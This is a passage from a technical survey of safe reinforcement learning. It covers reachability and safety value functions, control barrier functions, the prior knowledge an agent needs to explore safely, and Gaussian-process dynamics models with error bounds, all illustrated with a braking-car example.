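so the doomed state at 19 m has a positive value, even with no estimation error at all. With γ = 0.99 the value is −0.63, which has the right sign. But if the agent acts ten times a second, the same stop takes 40 steps, and γ = 0.99 gives 1.5. It then takes a γ of about 0.999 to get a negative value again (−0.73). As γ approaches 1 the discounted value approaches the true one, but learning slows down and errors build up more.

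Recent work deals with this in several ways. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the run continues after each step. A low γ then means that the run will probably end before the agent reaches the wall. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that earlier discounted equations change the meaning of the value function, and constructs one that keeps the boundary at zero in the right place. Its results agreed closely with Hamilton–Jacobi solutions in numerical tests.

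*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the value of a one-time reward, which the agent receives when it first arrives safely in a chosen base set of states. If the base set is "stopped before the wall", the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a car that stops safely after 40 steps has a value of 0.99^40, or 0.67, and a car that hits the wall has a value of 0. Discounting shrinks a positive value but never makes it zero. However, a safe arrival after 1,000 steps has a value of only 0.00004, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a neural network's output. Also, in a random environment, a positive value shows only that the agent may arrive safely.

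The margin is also harder to use when outcomes are random. If a wet patch gives the car a 10% chance of ending 5 m past the line and a 90% chance of stopping 5 m short, the average of the worst margins is +4 m, even though one run in ten crashes. Ganai, Gao and Herbert conclude that such an average is useless for constraints that must always hold. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robust version of the equation, which assumes the worst disturbance at each step. To learn its solution, an agent must experience those disturbances, which is easier in a simulator than on a road.

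The convergence guarantee also holds only for exact value functions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves that each update shrinks errors in Q by the factor γ when the update can produce any bounded function. As with ordinary value functions, the proof does not extend to neural networks.

### Earning reward inside the viable set

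A policy that maximises the safety value alone is not useful. The safest thing the car can do at any distance is brake. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use the safety value as a constraint. From viable starting states their method, RCRL, maximises reward subject to

V^π(s) ≥ 0

where V^π(s) is the smallest margin ahead under the agent's own policy π. From doomed starting states, it tries only to make the worst violation as small as possible. Because V^π describes the present policy and not the safest one, the states it marks as safe are those from which this policy will in fact stay safe.

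The viable states are not known in advance, so RCRL uses a Lagrange multiplier that depends on the state. A second network outputs this multiplier, λ(s), which rises wherever V^π(s) is negative. In a viable state, the policy can improve until the constraint holds and λ(s) stops rising. In a state that is not viable, no policy can satisfy the constraint, so λ(s) rises to its maximum and safety outweighs reward there.

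Yu and colleagues tested this on a point that moves along a line and must keep its position and speed between −5 and 5, with an acceleration of at most 0.5. Much like the braking car, the point needs room to stop. At a speed of 2 it needs a distance of 4, so it must start braking by position 1. The set that RCRL learned closely matched the exact one. In another test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle while staying at heights between 0.5 and 1.5. Over five training runs, RCRL learned a policy with no violations that still tracked the circle well within that range. An ordinary Lagrangian method tracked the circle more closely but left the range.

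RCRL provably converges to a locally optimal policy if the number of states is finite, the networks are smooth, and the step sizes keep shrinking on a particular schedule. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments have continuous states and a limited number of steps, and that the smoothness of neural networks remains an open question. The guarantee also covers only the end of training. Their agent broke the constraint more often early on because it explores the edge of the viable set.

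*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) points out that RCRL is limited to deterministic policies in deterministic environments, and that the worst violation is a poor objective once a violation is unavoidable. Suppose a robot cannot avoid going 2 m into a forbidden zone. Its worst violation is 2 m whether it leaves at once or stays 1 m inside for the rest of the run, so minimizing the worst violation gives it no incentive to leave.

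Their method, RESPO, replaces the margin with the probability of a violation. The agent learns a function p(s) from the rule

p(s) = 1 if s is a violation, and otherwise γ p(s′)

It then maximises

(1 − p(s)) × expected reward − p(s) × expected cost

on average over starting states, and a Lagrangian term pushes the expected cost towards zero where p(s) is low. If p(s) is 0.2, reward counts for 80% and cost for 20%. Since cost adds up over time, a robot inside a forbidden zone has a reason to leave it.

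In theory p(s) should describe the safest policy, but the agent trains it on its current policy. Ganai, Gong and colleagues therefore make p(s) learn more slowly than the policy and faster than λ. They prove that the method converges to a local optimum when the number of states is finite. When p(s) learned faster or slower than this, the agent became so cautious that it earned little reward.

RESPO was compared with seven other safe methods on simulated tasks with observations of up to 76 numbers. On a running task, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward of the safe methods. On a task with buttons and moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. A Lagrangian method with its cost limit set to zero had few violations in these tests but earned almost no reward.

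### Critics that estimate the probability of failure

A failure probability can also screen individual actions. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a critic with the rule

Q_safe(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise γ E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

and forbid every action whose estimate is above a threshold ε. The agent first learns the critic where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator, and then takes it into the real task.

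If the critic learns from everything the agent has done, including its poor early behaviour, it rates even a cautious action as dangerous when a random policy takes over afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which the critic itself screens the actions. They tested the method on simulated navigation, a four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand, and found substantially fewer falls and drops during later learning than with earlier methods.

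With a discount factor, these estimates are not true probabilities. From 19 m, the car hits the wall after about 31 steps even under full braking. The true probability of failure is 1, but the discounted estimate is 0.73 with γ = 0.99 and 0.04 with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.9, a threshold of 0.1 would let the agent drive into that state. The threshold and the discount factor need to suit the time between a mistake and its consequences, which depends on the unknown dynamics.

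*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the chance of failure, and proves that with high probability the true chance stays bounded throughout training. Some failures still occurred in its experiments, even with the threshold set to zero. The paper attributes them mainly to the network's errors early in training, which its theorem does not precisely account for.

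### Penalties that mark doomed states

An ordinary reward function can also separate viable states from those where a violation is unavoidable, if the penalty for a violation is large enough. *Safe Value Functions* proves that a finite penalty always suffices, and that a larger one does not make the optimal policy worse.

To see why, suppose the agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, and a violation ends the run with a penalty P. From a viable state, the best policy has a value of at least zero. From a state that is doomed to fail within H steps, the most the agent can get is

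(1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ) − γ^H P

From a doomed state, the car crashes within 40 steps even under full braking. With γ = 0.99, the first term is 33 and γ^H is 0.67, so any penalty above 50 makes the value of every doomed state negative. The sign of the value then shows whether a state is viable.

For a system that takes up to 1,000 steps to fail, such as a heavy ship, the same formula gives a required penalty of about 2.3 million. An agent that does not know the dynamics also does not know H, and *Safe Value Functions* notes that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

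A very large penalty can do harm when a neural network estimates the values, even though it does none under the theorem. If values range down to −2.3 million, an error of 0.01% of that range is 230, more than twice the highest total reward the agent could earn. The network's estimates then no longer distinguish good safe policies from poor ones. This may be part of why Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot earned no reward when they raised its penalty weight from 1 to 5.

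### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* lets the agent check safety one step at a time. In discrete time it is a function h(s) with two properties:

- h(s) is negative in every state that violates the constraint.
- Wherever h(s) is zero or more, some action leads to a next state with h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s), where α is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1.

If α is 0.1, h may fall by at most a tenth of its current value at each step. It can approach zero but never become negative, so an agent that starts with h(s) ≥ 0 and always picks actions that keep to this limit stays safe.

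For the car, h can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Full braking keeps h constant, so a suitable action always exists. Coasting for a tenth of a second at 10 m/s reduces h by 1 m. With α = 0.1, the agent may coast only while h is at least 10, which with weak brakes means at least 30 m from the wall. It has to start slowing down at 30 m, although it could safely wait until 20 m.

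This h is the car's safety value. The exact, undiscounted safety value is always a control barrier function, because the best action never lowers it. Without a formula for the stopping distance, engineers must design h by hand, and a cautious guess excludes many viable states. In Yu and colleagues' drone test, a drone using a hand-designed barrier function had no violations but flew horizontally instead of following the circle.

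Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, show that an ordinary value function can do the same job. They give the agent a reward of 1 for every step without a violation and end the run at the first violation. The best possible value is then

- 1/(1 − γ) in a viable state, or 100 with γ = 0.99
- (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) in a state doomed to fail within k steps
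- 0 in a state that violates the constraint

If every doomed state fails within H steps, no state has a value between the first figure and the second figure at k = H. For the car, with H = 40, this gap runs from 33 to 100. For any threshold R inside the gap, V(s) − R is a control barrier function. *NLBAC* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for the discounted total of a specially designed signal, and also proves that, under its exact policy update, the set of states that the policy keeps safe only grows.

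### What an error bound would buy

All these results concern exact value functions. To apply them to a neural network, an engineer would need to know how far the network's output can be from the exact value.

Suppose the estimated safety value of the braking car is wrong by at most 3 m in every state. If the estimate is above 3 m, the true value is above zero and the state is viable. This test can also reject viable states. At 10 m/s with weak brakes, every state beyond 20 m is viable, but the estimate is guaranteed to exceed 3 m only beyond 26 m.

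The bound does not ensure that the agent will choose a safe action there. At 21 m, full braking leaves a true margin of 1 m, while coasting for another 0.2 seconds leaves −1 m. With errors of up to 3 m, the estimates could be 0 m for braking and 2 m for coasting, so the agent would coast and the car could no longer stop in time. A separate estimate for the state itself could be as high as 4 m and pass the test. If the agent instead requires an estimate above 3 m for the action, that action is safe for one step. But it may lead to a state where no action passes, and there the agent cannot rely on the estimates to rank the actions correctly.

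Knowing one safe action in advance solves this. If full braking is known to be the safest response, an agent driving at 10 m/s and acting ten times a second can brake fully as soon as the estimate falls to 4 m. One step earlier the true margin was above 1 m, and that step used up at most 1 m, so the margin is still positive when braking starts. Safety filters with a fallback policy, discussed later, rely on this kind of knowledge. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) also obtain their guarantees for deep networks by treating the learned policy as untrusted and supervising it.

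The value function of Tan and colleagues tolerates errors better, because it has a gap where the safety value changes smoothly. They prove that V(s) − R is still a control barrier function, for suitable R and α, if the error is everywhere below

γ^H / (2 (1 − γ))

This is half the gap, or 33 for the car on a scale from 0 to 100. If the same kind of bound holds for the action values, then every safe action also ranks above every fatal one. Tan and colleagues call their bound very permissive, but it depends heavily on H. It allows an error of 45 in their example, where H = 10, but only 0.002 for a system that takes up to 1,000 steps to fail. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the latter to 184 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, but also makes bootstrapping errors build up ten times as much.

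### Why training does not supply the bound

A bound that holds in every state limits the largest error, while training reduces the average error over the states in the data. As with cost critics, the largest errors are likely to be in dangerous states, where the agent collects little data.

One way to estimate the largest error is to use the Bellman equation. If a network satisfies the discounted safety equation to within e in every state, its values are within e/(1 − γ) of the exact discounted solution. With γ = 0.99, e must be at most 3 cm to guarantee an error of at most 3 m. But the agent can check the equation only in states it has visited. Bounding the mismatch in other states requires knowing how quickly the network and the dynamics can change between states. A bound of 3 m would also not ensure that states with an estimate above 3 m are viable, because the discounted solution is itself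 about 2.5 m too high for the car when γ = 0.99 and the car acts ten times a second.

Tan and colleagues measured how far trained networks are from satisfying the barrier conditions. They trained each design of deep Q-network five times to balance a pole on a simulated cart, and sampled states from the whole range. *Validity* is the share of sampled states in which both conditions hold, and *coverage* is the share that the network marks as safe. An ideal function has a validity of 1 and as much coverage as possible.

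| Network | Reward (maximum 500) | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 493 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Output restricted to the possible range | 500 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Standard, with extra training on known violations | 465 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The standard network balanced the pole almost perfectly, yet its value function failed the conditions in more than half of the sampled states. High reward is therefore poor evidence that a value function separates safe states from unsafe ones. A network with both improvements had the best validity but lost some coverage. The extra training is possible because an engineer can list violations, such as a fallen pole, without the agent visiting them.

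Tan and colleagues then used the value functions to screen the actions of a random policy. Networks with higher validity generally kept the pole up more reliably, but even the best did not prevent every failure. For three simulated walking robots, they trained the value function on recorded data. Data from random behaviour gave the best results on two of them, ahead of data from experts. The value function had to screen random actions, which lead to states that experts rarely reach.

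In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), the agent switches to a learned safety policy when a critic detects danger. The number of mistakes varied widely between trained safety policies, from none in three runs with one to more than 25 with the worst. In a version of the cart task, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the critic had detected the danger but the switch came too late. Before a typical failure, the estimates from the ensemble of critics differed strongly, which suggests that the critics had little training data from those states.

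Researchers have still applied these methods to high-dimensional systems. *CrossSafe* (2026) aims to build safety filters that work across different robot bodies, and describes training reachability critics with standard actor-critic algorithms. Ganai, Gao and Herbert list published results with up to 112 state variables, and some that use camera images as input. At that size there is no exact solution for comparison, so the evidence is the number of violations in tests. Statistical methods, discussed later, can correct a learned safe set by testing it on fresh runs, but they too give a probability rather than a bound for every state. Kushwaha and Biron list the validity of learned Lyapunov functions under function approximation as an open problem. For barrier functions, Tan and colleagues state that no proof is possible while the dynamics are a complete black box, and suggest starting from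 a model with a known form but unknown parameters.

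## What must be known before learning can be safe

To be safe from its first step, an agent needs some knowledge of the dynamics in advance. Before that step it has no data from which to learn what its actions do, so a better function approximator doesn't help.

### Why the first step needs prior knowledge

Suppose the car with weak brakes is 21 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the agent holds each action for 0.2 seconds. The agent doesn't know which of the two pedals is the brake. A crash becomes unavoidable if it presses the accelerator, or if it presses neither pedal and coasts to 19 m from the wall. Choosing a pedal at random doesn't solve the problem. If the agent presses the left pedal with probability p and the right pedal otherwise, it crashes with probability p when the left pedal is the accelerator and 1 − p when the left pedal is the brake, so in at least one of these cases the probability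 of a crash is 50% or more.

The same argument shows more generally that no algorithm can guarantee a safe first step if each possible first action makes a violation unavoidable in at least one plausible environment. The proof does not depend on how the agent stores its values, so it applies to tables, neural networks and exact formulas.

Knowing the pedals but not the strength of the brakes is still not enough. Starting the first test further from the wall lowers the braking rate the car needs, but if any positive rate is possible, no distance is certain to be safe. Keeping the car parked is safe whatever its brakes are like, but gives no information about them. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) accordingly calls safe exploration "almost impossible" in a completely unknown environment.

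### How much knowledge is enough in a simple system

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study one of the simplest systems with continuous actions. The state is a single number x, such as a drone's position relative to a target, and it changes according to

next x = a x + b u + noise

where u is the control. The agent knows neither a nor b. It has to stay near zero with little control effort, and must always keep the expected next position, a x + b u, between two limits.

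If a and b could be anything, safe learning would be impossible. At x = 0 the agent can safely apply no control for one step, but the noise then moves it to, say, x = 1. From there, any control would take it past a limit for some values of a and b. Schiffer and Janson therefore assume that the agent knows a range for a and for b. They also assume that it knows a starting controller that keeps the expected position slightly inside the limits from anywhere the noise is likely to push it.

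When the noise is bounded, narrow ranges are enough to provide such a controller. The agent picks any a and b from the ranges and applies u = −(a/b) x, which would bring the expected position to zero if the guess were right. Apart from a small correction, this is safe if neither range is wider than

D / ((1 + a_max / b_min) (D + w))

for limits at −D and D and noise of at most w. With D = 10, w = 2, and a_max and b_min both equal to 1, the ranges can be 0.42 wide, so a could lie between 0.58 and 1 and b between 1 and 1.42. Wider ranges may also allow safe learning. Schiffer and Janson know of no work that has established exactly how much prior information an agent needs.

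With these assumptions, safety need not slow learning much. Regret, the total extra cost compared with the best controller in a chosen class, is at most of order T^(2/3) after T steps. The bound improves to order √T, the best possible rate even without a safety constraint, if the noise is often large enough to carry x from one limit to the other. For a million steps, the two bounds are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In both cases, the probability of any violation during the run shrinks faster than 1/T.

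Large noise helps the agent learn the dynamics. Under a proportional controller u = −K x, the next position is (a − bK) x plus noise, so the data determine only a − bK. With K = 0.5, for example, a system with a = 1 and b = 1 behaves exactly like one with a = 1.2 and b = 1.4. When noise pushes the position far enough out, the agent has to depart from the proportional rule to stay safe, which lets it learn a and b separately. With less noise, the agent has to spend longer adding small random nudges to its starting controller. The proofs cover only one-dimensional systems, and whether the √T rate holds more generally is an open question.

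### When safe actions teach the agent nothing

A safe starting point is necessary for safe learning but not always sufficient. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) considers a problem without states. In each round the learner chooses an action, suffers a loss and receives a noisy measurement of how close the action came to violating the constraint. The learner knows a family of functions that contains the true constraint, and it may choose only actions that are safe under every function in the family that fits the data so far.

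In one of their examples, the constraint is a weighted sum of the action's components, the weights are unknown, and the only action known to be safe is zero. Measuring the constraint at that action gives zero plus noise, whatever the weights are, so the learner can repeat it for a million rounds without learning anything about them.

Their lower bound applies to any set of safe actions with two properties:

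- Even exact knowledge of the constraint for every action in the set does not show that any action outside it is safe.
- The best action in the set loses at least c more per round than the best safe action overall.

A learner that starts with such a set and must avoid violations can never leave it. Its regret therefore grows by at least c in every round, reaching at least c × T after T rounds. With c = 0.1, that is at least 100,000 after a million rounds, and more experience cannot bring the regret per round below c.

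The result is very different if, for the same kind of weighted sum with d components, the learner knows that every action of length up to r is safe. It can then learn the weights by trying small actions in every direction, and use them to work out which larger actions are safe. Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm picks a promising action and scales it down until it is certain to be safe. Its regret bound grows as (d/r) √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

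The trap also disappears if only the sum of the constraint values over all rounds has to stay small. The learner may then try any action that the data have not ruled out, and learn from the violations. Several of the linear-feature algorithms described earlier work this way, so they don't need a known safe policy.

Sridharan and Yoo leave problems with more than one state to future work. Their lower bound still matters for reinforcement learning, which includes problems with only one state. An algorithm that always learned safely and efficiently would have to succeed on those too.

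Yang and colleagues do treat states, in deterministic environments. For each state and action, their agent keeps a set of next states that are still possible. It stays inside a *feasible zone*, a set of state-action pairs for which every possible next state satisfies the constraint and has at least one action that forms a pair in the zone. They prove that the largest zone for the agent's current knowledge can grow only if data from inside it rule out possible next states for pairs outside it. Ruling these out requires some assumption of continuity.

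For example, suppose tests show that the car brakes at 3 m/s² at a speed of 5 m/s. Without continuity, the brakes might fail completely at 5.1 m/s. If the braking rate can change by at most 0.1 m/s² for each extra metre per second, it is at least 2.5 m/s² at 10 m/s, and the car can stop within 20 m. The agent can then test higher speeds and extend the zone again. Eventually neither the zone nor the model improves further, which Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium. Their algorithm came close to it within a few rounds on classic control tasks, without any violations.

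### Safe policies beyond an unsafe gap

Continuity lets the agent extend its safe set only outwards from where it started. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) describes this with a rule for adding policy settings to the safe set. For a single constraint, a new setting z′ qualifies if some setting z in the set satisfies

h(z) − δ − L × distance(z, z′) ≥ 0

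where h(z) is the safety margin of z, δ allows for imprecise measurements and L limits how quickly the margin can change.

Suppose a drone has to fly past a tree of unknown width, and each policy is a fixed distance to the left or right of the trunk's centre. The tree extends 1 m to each side, L is 1 and δ is negligible. When the drone passes 4 m to the left, it measures a margin of 3 m, so it may try any distance down to 1 m on the left. When it passes 2 m to the left, the margin is 1 m and the limit is the same. The rule never allows it to try the right-hand side, however many flights it makes. If the right-hand route is two seconds faster, the drone loses two seconds on every flight, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

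SafeOpt, an algorithm that improves a robot's policy by testing one setting after another, has this limitation. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) overcomes it by interrupting trials. The method first learns which policies are safe from which states. It then tries an uncertified policy, and switches to a known safe one when the robot reaches the edge of the region where the safe policy still works. Under suitable assumptions, this finds the best safe policy overall while avoiding failures with high probability. Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm has to balance a rod.

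The drone could find the right-hand route in this way, because the gap is only in the list of policies and flying that route never takes it through the tree. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) instead uses optimistic estimates of safety to search across separate safe regions, but each step is then safe only with a chosen probability. If that probability were 95% and the steps were independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without a failure would be only 0.6%.

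Interrupting a trial does not help when unsafe states separate the agent from a safe one. A rover cannot safely reach a site if every route there crosses a ravine. It can also get stuck in a safe place, such as a crater with steep walls. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore restricts the agent to states that it can both reach and leave through safe states.

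Many exploration guarantees rule out such traps by assuming *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that most physical systems don't satisfy this assumption, because they would break before the agent had explored much. It proves that restricting the agent to the full set of policies guaranteed safe in this sense is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. Its practical algorithm considers only some of the safe policies and may miss the best one.

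### Forms of prior knowledge

The table shows what different kinds of prior knowledge can do for the car.

| Prior knowledge | What it rules out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A safe starting policy or set | having no safe first action | whether anything faster or closer to the wall is safe |
| A smoothness bound | brakes that work at 5 m/s and fail at 5.1 m/s | gradual changes within the bound |
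| A simulator with bounded error | stopping distances far from the simulated ones | the exact distance within the error bound |
| Logged data | frequent failures under the logged conditions | rare failures, and conditions missing from the logs |
| The ability to reset | staying stuck in a trap | damage before the reset |

A safe start is the most common requirement. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), which presents a method for tuning controllers, still assumes one. Baumann and colleagues suggest that an engineer can often find one from a simulation or from knowledge of the robot. A policy's safety in simulation is useful evidence that it will be safe in reality, but it is a guarantee only if the simulator's error has a known bound. For example, if real stopping distances exceed simulated ones by at most 10%, a simulated distance of 18 m means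 at most 19.8 m on the road.

An agent can learn without risk if it has a very accurate simulator or a huge set of recorded data. Yang and colleagues note that perfect simulators are rare for robots and cars, and that an agent trained in a simulator still faces uncertainty when it leaves the region it knows. Recorded data have a similar weakness. If 10,000 independent stops on a dry road include no failure, the failure rate for such stops is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but the data provide very little information about stops on a wet road.

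Yang and colleagues assume one kind of reset, in which the agent can start a run in any state but cannot end it just before a violation. The agent can therefore start on the far side of a ravine if a feasible zone there is already known, but it still needs a safe policy for the rest of the run.

### Accepting a limited number of failures

An agent without enough prior knowledge to avoid every failure can still aim to fail only a limited number of times. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) considers a set of actions, some of which cause damage with an unknown probability. The agent tries them all and permanently discards an action the first time it causes damage. It never discards a safe action, and an action that causes damage with probability μ lasts 1/μ tries on average. The expected number of unsafe uses is therefore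 at most the sum of 1/μ over the unsafe actions, however long the agent runs. For three unsafe actions with damage probabilities of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, this bound is 111 uses, of which at most three cause damage.

If a small failure rate is acceptable, one failure is not enough to discard an action. For this case, Castellano and colleagues use a statistical test that accumulates evidence over repeated tries. If an action counts as unsafe when it fails more than 10% of the time, and the test may wrongly discard at most 5% of the actions that fail no more than 5% of the time, the agent needs up to about 146 tries on average to detect each unsafe action.

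In problems with states, an action may cause damage only many steps later. The agent marks a state-action pair as unsafe if it causes damage, or if it leads to a state where every action is already marked. The expected number of trials needed to find all unsafe pairs is at most

(L + 1) (S A / ρ) log(S A + 1)

for S states and A actions. L is the longest delay between an unsafe action and the damage, and ρ is the smallest transition probability that is not zero. For the car's table of 15,000 pairs, with L = 40 and no randomness, the bound is about 6 million trials. The number of crashes is much smaller. The agent never retries a marked pair, so it can crash at most once per pair, or 15,000 times. For the walking robot with 10^23 pairs, the bound on trials exceeds 10^24.

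The theorem also assumes that the agent can try any action in any state on demand, a very powerful form of reset. In the car example, this means placing the car 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s whenever the algorithm requires it. In a less artificial test, Castellano and colleagues let a simulated robot learn over two million runs which actions led to collisions with walls and an obstacle. A second agent used this knowledge while learning to reach a goal, and succeeded in all 100 test runs. Ordinary Q-learning succeeded in 49 after 20,000 training runs, but this comparison leaves out the two million runs used to find the unsafe actions.

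A companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), allows a fixed amount of damage in each run. The agent learns the smallest damage budget that is certain to be enough after each action. To do this, it needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1%, sampling each pair in the car's table about 2,100 times finds them all with 95% probability. However, the method samples dangerous pairs as often as safe ones, so it should be used in a simulator.

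### What a better network could fix

An agent that does not know the dynamics cannot tell which action would keep it safe, even with a perfect function approximator and unlimited computing power. It could also get stuck repeating safe actions that give it no new information, or in a safe region cut off from better ones. Methods without neural networks have the same difficulties, which is why DOPE and OPSE-LCMDP need a known safe policy to avoid violations in every run.

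Some difficulties remain even when the dynamics are known exactly. An engineer still needs a neural network to estimate the safety value of a complex robot, and the network's largest error is unknown. Function approximation can also make bootstrapping unstable and cause the network to forget dangers it has learned.

The agent has no data on some states because it doesn't know whether it can visit them safely. A table would have no information about such a state, but a network gives an estimate that looks like any other. An engineer can calculate how quickly the network's output changes from one state to the next, but this doesn't limit how quickly the car's actual braking changes. Larger networks, better training and several critics can reduce errors in the estimates, but ruling out brakes that fail at 5.1 m/s takes either knowledge of the car or a test at that speed.

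## Learned dynamics models with error bounds

A test at one speed also gives some information about the brakes at nearby speeds, and a statistical model can estimate how much. If the agent knows only that full braking slows the car at between 2.5 and 5 m/s², it must allow 20 m to stop from 10 m/s. If tests narrow the range to between 4 and 5 m/s², 12.5 m is enough. Planning for the weakest braking in the range is safe as long as the range contains the true rate.

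A learned dynamics model with error bounds can provide the constraint guarantee that a neural cost critic lacks. For Gaussian process models, theorems give conditions under which the bounds contain the true dynamics.

### Predictions with error bars

A Gaussian process gives a prediction μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) at every point z. For dynamics, z combines a state and an action, and a separate Gaussian process predicts each number in the next state. The designer supplies a prior guess m(z) and a kernel k(z, z′), which describes how closely the values at two points are related. After some noisy measurements y,

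μ(z) = m(z) + kᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − kᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured points, k contains those between z and each measured point, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. The first formula corrects the prior guess by a weighted sum of the differences between the measurements and that guess. The second subtracts the uncertainty that the data remove, an amount that is large near the measured points and almost zero far from them.

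Suppose the braking rate varies with speed. The prior guess is 3.75 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.625, so the range within two standard deviations is 2.5 to 5 m/s². The agent tests the brakes once at 10 m/s, far from the wall, and measures 4.64 m/s² with a noise of 0.27. The new ranges depend on the kernel's *length scale*, roughly the difference in speed over which braking rates stay similar.

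| Speed | Range before the test | After it, length scale 5 m/s | After it, length scale 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 to 5 | 3.2 to 5 | 4.0 to 5 |
| 10 m/s | 2.5 to 5 | 4.0 to 5 | 4.0 to 5 |
| 12 m/s | 2.5 to 5 | 3.8 to 5 | 4.0 to 5 |
| 20 m/s | 2.5 to 5 | 2.6 to 5 | 3.9 to 5 |

With the shorter length scale, the agent also needs tests at lower speeds before it can rely on 12.5 m, because the car passes through those speeds as it stops. With the longer one, a single test is nearly enough for the whole stop. But if the brakes fade and slow the car at only 3 m/s² at 20 m/s, the range in the last column is wrong. The reliability of the error bars therefore depends on the designer's choice of kernel.

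### The set of plausible dynamics

The ranges at all points together define a confidence set, which contains every function f that satisfies

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z)

at every point z and for every number in the state. The table used β = 2, which covers about 95% of cases at a single point. An agent visits many points, however, and the ranges have to hold at all of them together. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses

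β = B + √(2 (γ + 1 + ln(d/δ)))

where d is the number of state dimensions. The *information gain* γ is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about the function. B limits how far the true dynamics can depart from the prior guess, in a measure that also counts how sharply they vary. If B is correct and the noise is Gaussian, the true dynamics lie in the set at all points and after every update, with probability at least 1 − δ.

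With B = 1, γ = 10, one dimension and δ = 0.05, β is 6.3. For the car, a prediction of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 then gives a range from 2.9 to 6.1, and the stopping distance rises from 12.5 m to 17 m. The agent cannot learn B from its data, so B is part of the prior knowledge that safe learning requires.

Given the set, the agent accepts a policy only if it meets the constraint under every function in it:

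max over plausible f of J_C(π, f) ≤ d_C

where d_C is the cost limit. As data arrive the set shrinks, and more policies qualify. At least one must qualify at the start, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The worst plausible dynamics for the car are the weakest brakes. The worst case for a drone may push it left in one place and right in another, and searching all possible dynamics functions for that case is usually impractical. The methods below differ mainly in how they avoid this search.

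### Checking one step at a time on a grid

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) aim to keep a system in its *region of attraction*, the states from which the policy brings it back to a target, such as a pendulum standing upright. They use a Lyapunov function v(x) that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If one step of the policy lowers v from every state where v(x) ≤ c, the system can never leave this set of states, called a *level set*, and eventually reaches the target, so they need to look only one step ahead.

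When the dynamics are uncertain, so is the value of v at the next state. But if v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, that value is at most

u(x, a) = v(μ(x, a)) + L_v β σ(x, a)

under all plausible dynamics. The agent can therefore check whether u(x, π(x)) is below v(x).

A program can't check infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues use a grid. If no state is further than τ from a grid point, it is enough that at every grid point in the level set

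u(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L τ, with L = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

where L_f and L_π limit how quickly the dynamics and the policy can change. If all three limits are 1, then L is 3, and a τ of 0.01 requires v to fall by more than 0.03 at each grid point. Very close to the target, v is smaller than this, so a program has to exempt a small region there. Like the other grid methods described earlier, this one is practical only for systems with few dimensions.

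The policy can be a neural network, because the proof needs only a limit on how quickly the network's output changes with its input, which a program can calculate from the weights. Safety does not depend on how well the network performs the task.

To learn more, the agent selects the state and action with the widest range of possible outcomes among those certain to keep it in the level set. It uses the current policy as a backup. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that after a finite number of measurements, the agent has explored at least as far as an ideal learner that knows v at the next state to within a chosen error. The proof assumes that the agent can reach any state it selects within the level set.

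They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to push it back upright once it leans past a certain angle. The prior model had too small a mass and no friction, and the policy was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum had never fallen. However, they fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value made learning slow, so, as they point out, the high-probability guarantee holds for each state separately and not for all states jointly.

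### Planning a way back

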